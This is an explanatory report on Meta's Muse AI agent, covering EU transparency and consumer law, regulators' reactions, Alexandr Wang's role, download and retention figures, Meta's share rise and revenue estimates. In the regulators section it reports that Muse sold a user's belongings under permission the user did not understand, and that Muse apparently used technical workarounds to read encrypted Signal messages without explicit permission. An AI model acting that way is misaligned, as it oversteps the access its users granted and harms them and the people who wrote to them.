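- **Transparency.** People who deal directly with an AI system must be told so, unless it is obvious. Companies must also mark certain AI-generated content so that software can detect it.

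The transparency duty is easy to meet for Muse's own users, who know they are talking to an AI. Its meaning is less clear for the people Muse contacts. If Muse drafts an email and the designer approves it, her client might reasonably regard it as her email. If Muse exchanges six messages with a hotel by itself, the receptionist is closer to dealing directly with an AI. A short line in the email saying that an AI assistant wrote it would avoid the problem.

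### How the EU version differs from the American one

The agent itself seems much the same in both places. The main differences are in payment, the choice of local services, and features that Meta has not yet brought to Europe.

| Feature | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 18 | 18 |
| WhatsApp | Yes | Yes |
| iPad app | Since 7 October | Probably, because it shares a store listing with the iPhone app |
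| Connectors | Global services and US partners | Global services and local partners |
| Payment | Link, with a one-time card | Unclear |
| Training on conversations | On unless the user turns it off | On unless the user turns it off; private messages excluded |
| Price | Free, $20 or $100 a month | Free, with paid plans; no published price list |
| Phone calls by Muse | Paying users | Not announced |
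| AI glasses | Promised at launch | Due in the coming months |

It is unclear whether Meta also excludes private messages from training in the United States. Telecompaper describes the companies' promise to the Irish regulator as covering Europe, so it may not protect Americans.

GeekRadar notes that Meta has named its local partners in Britain but not in the EU. Users can check Muse's settings for a connector to their own supermarket or railway. Faisal reports that Meta is also working with local brands to make their websites easier for the agent to use.

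Europeans who want to shop with Muse may need another way to pay, because Link's wallet for agents did not cover the EU. European banks also generally require customers to confirm online card payments, often in the bank's app, so Muse may be unable to finish a purchase without the user.

EU law gives shoppers one advantage if Muse buys the wrong thing. People can return most goods they buy online from a business within 14 days of delivery, without giving a reason. Suppose a teacher in Germany asks for a white lamp and Muse orders a black one for €70 plus €6 delivery. She can return it for a full €76 refund, though she may have to pay the return postage. In the United States she would depend on the shop's policy or Link's protections. The EU right does not cover goods made to order, hotel bookings for fixed dates or concert tickets, so she has more reason to check those purchases carefully.

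Prices may vary between EU countries, and the app will show the local price before users subscribe. Muse Charm, a pocket-sized device for using the agent that Meta sells for $299 in the United States, has no European release date, according to DoNews' *Meta Muse AI应用正式上线欧盟App Store*.

### Regulators' reactions to the launches

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, responded on the day Muse launched in the UK. In the *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its head, Paul Arnold, said the ICO had reminded Meta of its duties before the launch. He said users and the wider public must be able to "meaningfully understand and control how their personal data is used". The reference to the wider public matters because it covers people such as the designer's client.

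Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which will let the regulator examine the technology and users' feedback as Muse develops. This should help the regulator notice problems early, but it does not mean that the regulator has approved Muse. Arnold stressed that Meta is responsible for complying with the law. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that Richard Nevinson, an official at the regulator, had similarly said in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". If Muse sends a client's details to the wrong person, Meta can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone.

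Two other British regulators issued warnings the same day, according to *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026). The Competition and Markets Authority pointed to consumer law, and the Financial Conduct Authority pointed to the rules for financial services. An agent that only compares savings accounts may be treated differently from one that moves the money.

One incident with Muse shows why regulators care whether people understand the controls. In *Meta launches Muse in the EU*, Hutchinson (2026) describes a user who unknowingly gave Muse permission to sell their belongings on Facebook Marketplace. Muse sold the items and arranged for the buyer to collect them from the user's home. The user had technically granted permission, so a record of consent would not have shown the problem.

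Hutchinson also cites a Reuters report from November that Muse had used technical workarounds to read encrypted messages in other apps, including Signal, without explicit permission. This resembles Jason Aten's complaint about messages on his Mac, and it is more serious under the GDPR than a confusing settings screen. If Muse reads messages that its user never agreed to share, Meta will find it hard to show a legal basis for using data from the user or from the people who wrote to them.

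Ireland's Data Protection Commission plans to keep assessing agents with the other EU data protection authorities, and will take action if companies break their promises. In September, it was already expecting more cases about agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Users elsewhere in the EU can complain to their own country's authority, which would normally work with the Irish regulator on a case about Meta.

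*EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the day after Muse launched in the EU, the bloc's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said more investigations into AI and cloud services were coming. This does not mean the Commission is investigating Muse. If it ever does, the most likely subject is the agent's place in WhatsApp, because the Commission has already found that shutting out competing assistants there could do irreparable harm.

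## Alexandr Wang and the evidence on Muse's success

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has become the public face of Muse. On 10 October 2026, the Israeli business newspaper Globes published a profile of him, *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* ("The hipster billionaire behind Meta's successful AI agent"), translated into Hebrew from a *Wall Street Journal* article by Meghan Bobrowsky. She credits Wang with taking Muse to the top of the app charts and bringing Meta back into the AI race, but writes that he caused resentment among employees in the process.

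*留鯔魚頭、愛迷因的汪滔 助MetaAI應用暴紅* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, appears to summarise the same article. Wang is 29, left MIT without a degree and co-founded Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a stake in Scale and hired him. He and Mark Zuckerberg built a research group called TBD Lab, with its own area beside Zuckerberg's office. The group's secrecy and some members' pay packages, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, angered other employees. Wang wears a mullet, meme T-shirts and Crocs, and promotes Muse on X with jokes about its mascot, Jolly.

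The first model from Wang's team, Muse Spark, did not match the best models of its time. Meta's reputation recovered mainly after the agent came out, so Bobrowsky's case for Wang depends heavily on how well Muse is really doing.

### How Meta Superintelligence Labs began

*A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts a story that Wang and Zuckerberg told on *Cheeky Pint*, a podcast hosted by John Collison. In April 2025, after the lukewarm reception of Llama 4, Zuckerberg was asking people for advice. He messaged Wang on WhatsApp, and they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Wang's first principle was that a few excellent researchers matter more than a large staff, and his second was to be willing to start over from scratch.

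The first principle also helps explain the resentment. A company that relies on a few researchers will pay them far more than its other employees, who will notice the difference.

Wang gave more detail to another podcaster, David Senra, in an interview translated in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). Meta acquired 49 per cent of Scale in a deal that took only five or six weeks. Wang and Nat Friedman, a colleague at the new lab, then helped Zuckerberg write his 2025 memo on "personal superintelligence".

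The idea for the product became more concrete in early 2026, when Friedman began using OpenClaw. He told his agent that he wanted to drink more water, and it watched him through a camera and praised him when he did. Wang said Friedman was excited and frightened. In February the team built a prototype in a week or two, then spent seven months making it reliable. They listed more than a hundred things the agent should be able to do, and tested and trained it on each. Wang said fewer than 200 people worked on Muse.

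These are the founders' own recollections, told in the weeks after a successful launch. Collison also has an interest in Muse because he co-founded Stripe, whose Link service handles Muse's payments.

On the podcast, Zuckerberg recalled discussing, late in 2025, a cheque for "$100 billion or $200 billion" and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. At an executive gathering in Hawaii around the same time, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took Wang aside several times and, as he remembers it, warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". She meant the AI model the lab was developing, since Muse did not exist yet. A popular agent helps justify the spending only if it brings in money or makes Meta's other products more valuable.

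### Downloads and the App Store chart

The published download figures are estimates by Sensor Tower, an outside firm. 赵 reported in *Meta AI主管Alexandr Wang：为何我要做Muse* that Muse had 2.8 million downloads from the US and Canadian App Stores in its first 12 days, more than double ChatGPT's 1.3 million over the same number of days. The total passed five million by 1 October and reached 10.9 million by 18 October.

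Readers may also see a figure of 6.6 million, but it is unclear who estimated it or which phones and dates it covers. If it belongs to the same series, it would fit the days around the iPad release.

Only 11 other apps have reached ten million US downloads within 40 days, according to Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026). All but two are games, such as Fortnite and Pokémon GO. The others are Disney+ and Threads, Meta's competitor to X. Threads lost most of its daily users within weeks of its 2023 launch and took much longer to win a lasting audience, so investors can infer little about the following months from a record launch.

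IT之家's *Meta AI助手Muse上线40天美国下载量破千万，仅11款应用曾达成该纪录* (2026) compares Muse's more than 10 million US downloads in its first 40 days with 3.7 million for ChatGPT, 500,000 for Grok and 200,000 for Claude over the same period after their launches. The comparison exaggerates Muse's lead over ChatGPT, whose app was released only for the iPhone at first, six months after the website, when many people were already using ChatGPT without it. Meta released Muse for both iPhone and Android on the first day. ChatGPT had about 15 million downloads worldwide in its first 40 days, but it was also available in more countries than Muse.

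Meta also promoted Muse heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 23 per cent of Meta's advertising spending in September and 39 per cent in October. Muse rose from 73rd to 21st among US brands by how often people saw its ads. EconoTimes points out that the spending figures are shares, not dollar amounts, so nobody outside Meta can work out what each new user cost. Demand for Muse will be easier to judge when Meta advertises it less.

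Muse's weeks at the top of the App Store add little evidence of success beyond the download figures. Hall reported that it overtook ChatGPT as the top free iPhone app in the United States around 18 September and was still first on 7 October. Apple does not publish its formula for the chart, but the ranking mainly reflects recent downloads. A heavily advertised new app can therefore rank first before many people use it regularly, and an app that nearly everyone has already installed can fall while millions still use it every day.

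### How many people use Muse

Retention, the share of new users still using an app after a given time, is more informative than the number of downloads because someone may download Muse, open it once, look at the permission screen and delete it. Of every 100 Americans who installed Muse, about 30 were using it after a week and 23 after two weeks, compared with averages of 19 and 16 for its competitors. This is the best evidence that Muse's appeal goes beyond its advertising. However, two weeks is a short test, and Sensor Tower could not yet measure how many users stayed for six months.

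The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal Meta data showing that more than three million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than four million used it in some way. The extra million probably include people who opened the app to look at a result or a suggestion without giving a prompt.

On 21 October Zuckerberg told financial analysts that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Five days earlier, Sensor Tower's count of daily users had reached 2.5 million for the first time, 15 per cent more than the week before. So about a quarter of the people with accounts may have been using Muse on a given day.

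| Measure | Figure | Date in 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 10.9 million | 18 October | Whether people used the app again |
| Accounts | More than 10 million | 21 October | Whether the owners are still active |
| People who gave a prompt that week | More than 3 million | About 1 October | Whether Muse did what they asked |
| Daily users | 2.5 million | 16 October | Whether they finished any tasks |
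| Users remaining after two weeks | 23 per cent | By 18 October | Whether they stay for months |
| Paying subscribers | Unknown | None | How much money Muse earns |

These figures come from before the British and EU launches, so Muse may have many more users now.

None of them counts completed tasks. Daily use can even be a misleading measure of an agent's success. The teacher who asks Muse for a lamp might open the app once, approve the order and close it. Another user might open it six times because the agent keeps getting stuck, and would look more active despite having a worse experience. On 25 September the Chinese financial site that published 赵's article reported that Muse's service had degraded, tasks were failing and Meta was running short of computing power for it. It also reported that Muse had not yet reached a million daily users. If that figure was right, daily use more than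 doubled in the next three weeks, but that growth would also have put more strain on the service.

Meta could settle much of the question of Muse's success by publishing what share of tasks Muse finishes without the user stepping in, and how many subscribers renew.

### The 11 per cent rise in Meta's shares

Meta's shares rose 11.43 per cent on Monday 21 September, to $741.25. Dina (2026), in *Meta jumps 11% as investors bet on its Muse agent*, links the rise to Muse's place in the download charts. But the same morning, the Wells Fargo analyst Ken Gawrelski raised his price target for the shares from $640 to $796, and an increase that large can move a share price by itself. The rise came within a day of Amazon's block on Muse.

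Meta's market value grew by about $234 billion over five trading days. The investor Adam Khoo argued on X that this made the money Zuckerberg spent hiring Wang look much less crazy. But a share price reflects what investors expect the whole company to earn, including from advertising, and investors can change their minds quickly. Veiga reported that the shares were 5.7 per cent higher on 21 October than at the start of the year. Without that Monday's rise, and with everything else the same, they would have been about 5 per cent lower.

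### The $1,000 savings challenge

A few days after the launch, Wang asked on X whether Muse could "make you $1000", and started the hashtag #MuseMoneyChallenge. Dina (2026), in *Meta’s AI chief wants Muse to make you $1,000*, draws together the replies that Business Insider and Axios had collected:

- Joseph Devoy, a startup founder, wrote that Muse found him car insurance for $3,500 a year less, bought it and cancelled his old policy in about five minutes.
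- Nick Prince, a product manager at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, credited Muse with saving him $1,250 at a car dealership by steering him away from extras and a large fee.
- One user got a refund for a book subscription that his wife had forgotten to cancel a year earlier.
- Another found an unused $200 gift card from the phone company Verizon.
- A fifth reported that Muse had noticed a fraudulent recurring charge that the bank had missed.

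Many of the replies came from Meta employees, who wrote about phone bills, insurance and returned furniture. Business Insider did not say how many. Nobody independently checked the savings, and none of the posts included before-and-after figures that would let others check them.

The stories are plausible, because many people pay for forgotten subscriptions and overpriced insurance. But they are a poor guide to what an ordinary user would save, because people who saved nothing had little reason to reply. A cheaper policy may also cover less or have a larger excess, the part of a claim that the customer pays. Devoy might have found the same policy on a price comparison site, so Muse may have saved him some effort but no money.

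A fair test would compare the bills of randomly chosen users, for several months before and after they started using Muse, with those of similar people who looked for savings without it. An individual can do a simpler version by writing down what they pay for insurance, phone and subscriptions, then asking Muse to find equivalent offers. The net saving is the reduction in those bills minus the cost of any paid plan, which is at least $240 a year.

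### What Muse could earn

Meta's investors are asking whether Muse can earn enough to justify what the company is spending on AI. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly to build AI infrastructure. That is nearly double the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. From July to September it spent $34.9 billion, and its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus $2.1 billion, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier.

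Subscriptions are the obvious source of income. Meta could also take a share of the purchases Muse makes, though it is unclear whether it does. The table gives a rough estimate based on ten million accounts. The percentages and monthly spending are assumptions, chosen to be easy to change.

| Source | Assumption | Income per year |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 5 per cent of accounts pay; four-fifths of them choose the $20 plan and the rest the $100 plan | $216 million |
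| Share of purchases | 4 million people spend $50 a month through Muse, and Meta keeps 2 per cent | $48 million |
| Total | | $264 million |

At $140 billion a year, Meta's capital spending reaches $264 million in less than 17 hours. If Muse had a billion accounts and the percentages stayed the same, the income would be $26.4 billion, or about 19 per cent of that spending. A billion accounts is conceivable, since 3.64 billion people use Meta's apps every day, and a billion is just over a quarter of them, but it is a hundred times as many as Muse had in October.

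The comparison is somewhat unfair to Muse, because data centres last for years and Meta also uses them to choose the ads and posts people see on Facebook and Instagram. But $264 million would be less than 2 per cent of even a tenth of the spending. The estimate also leaves out the cost of running the agent, much of it for people who pay nothing.

Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more money per user than Meta's apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). Meta's revenue last quarter works out at about $5.90 a month for each daily user of its apps. In the estimate above, Muse earns $2.20 a month per account. Muse would reach $5.90 from subscriptions alone if about one account in six paid. The target is higher in the United States, where Muse had most of its users in October, because advertisers pay much more than the worldwide average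 to reach Americans.

### Optimistic and sceptical analysts

Gawrelski argues in Muse's favour that Meta "now has a story to tell" about AI, and that heavy users could bring in a lot of subscription revenue. Meta can promote Muse to billions of people, and its revenue grew 26 per cent in a year, so it can pay for the agent while it finds customers. A smaller company would find these advantages hard to copy. Muse also keeps more of its new users than its competitors do. People who have connected their email, calendar and shops may be reluctant to set everything up again with another agent, so early users could be valuable for years.

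The sceptics mostly accept that Muse is popular. Two days after Meta's shares jumped, גלעד (2026) reported in the Globes article *מטא מציגה עוזר אישי. האם הוא שווה את הזינוק במניה?* that experts warned the financial model was still unclear and revenue might be a long way off. Melissa Otto, who leads research at Visible Alpha, part of S&P Global, wrote in October that investors still wanted to know how Meta's spending would earn them a return. OpenAI and Google are also releasing competing agents, which could force Meta to keep prices low.

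Heavy users may be less profitable than Gawrelski hopes. The $100 plan allows about 13 billion tokens a month, so a subscriber who used them all would pay Meta less than one cent per million tokens. Software developers usually pay many times that for a leading model. Most subscribers will use far less than their allowance, and Meta's own costs are lower than the prices developers pay. But the people most willing to pay for an agent are often the ones who give it the most work, and they pay a flat fee.

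Gawrelski's case is strongest if hundreds of millions of people use Muse habitually, because a small payment from each would add up. The sceptics have the better argument about Muse's first six weeks, when Meta could show rapid growth and good early retention but published no subscription revenue figures.
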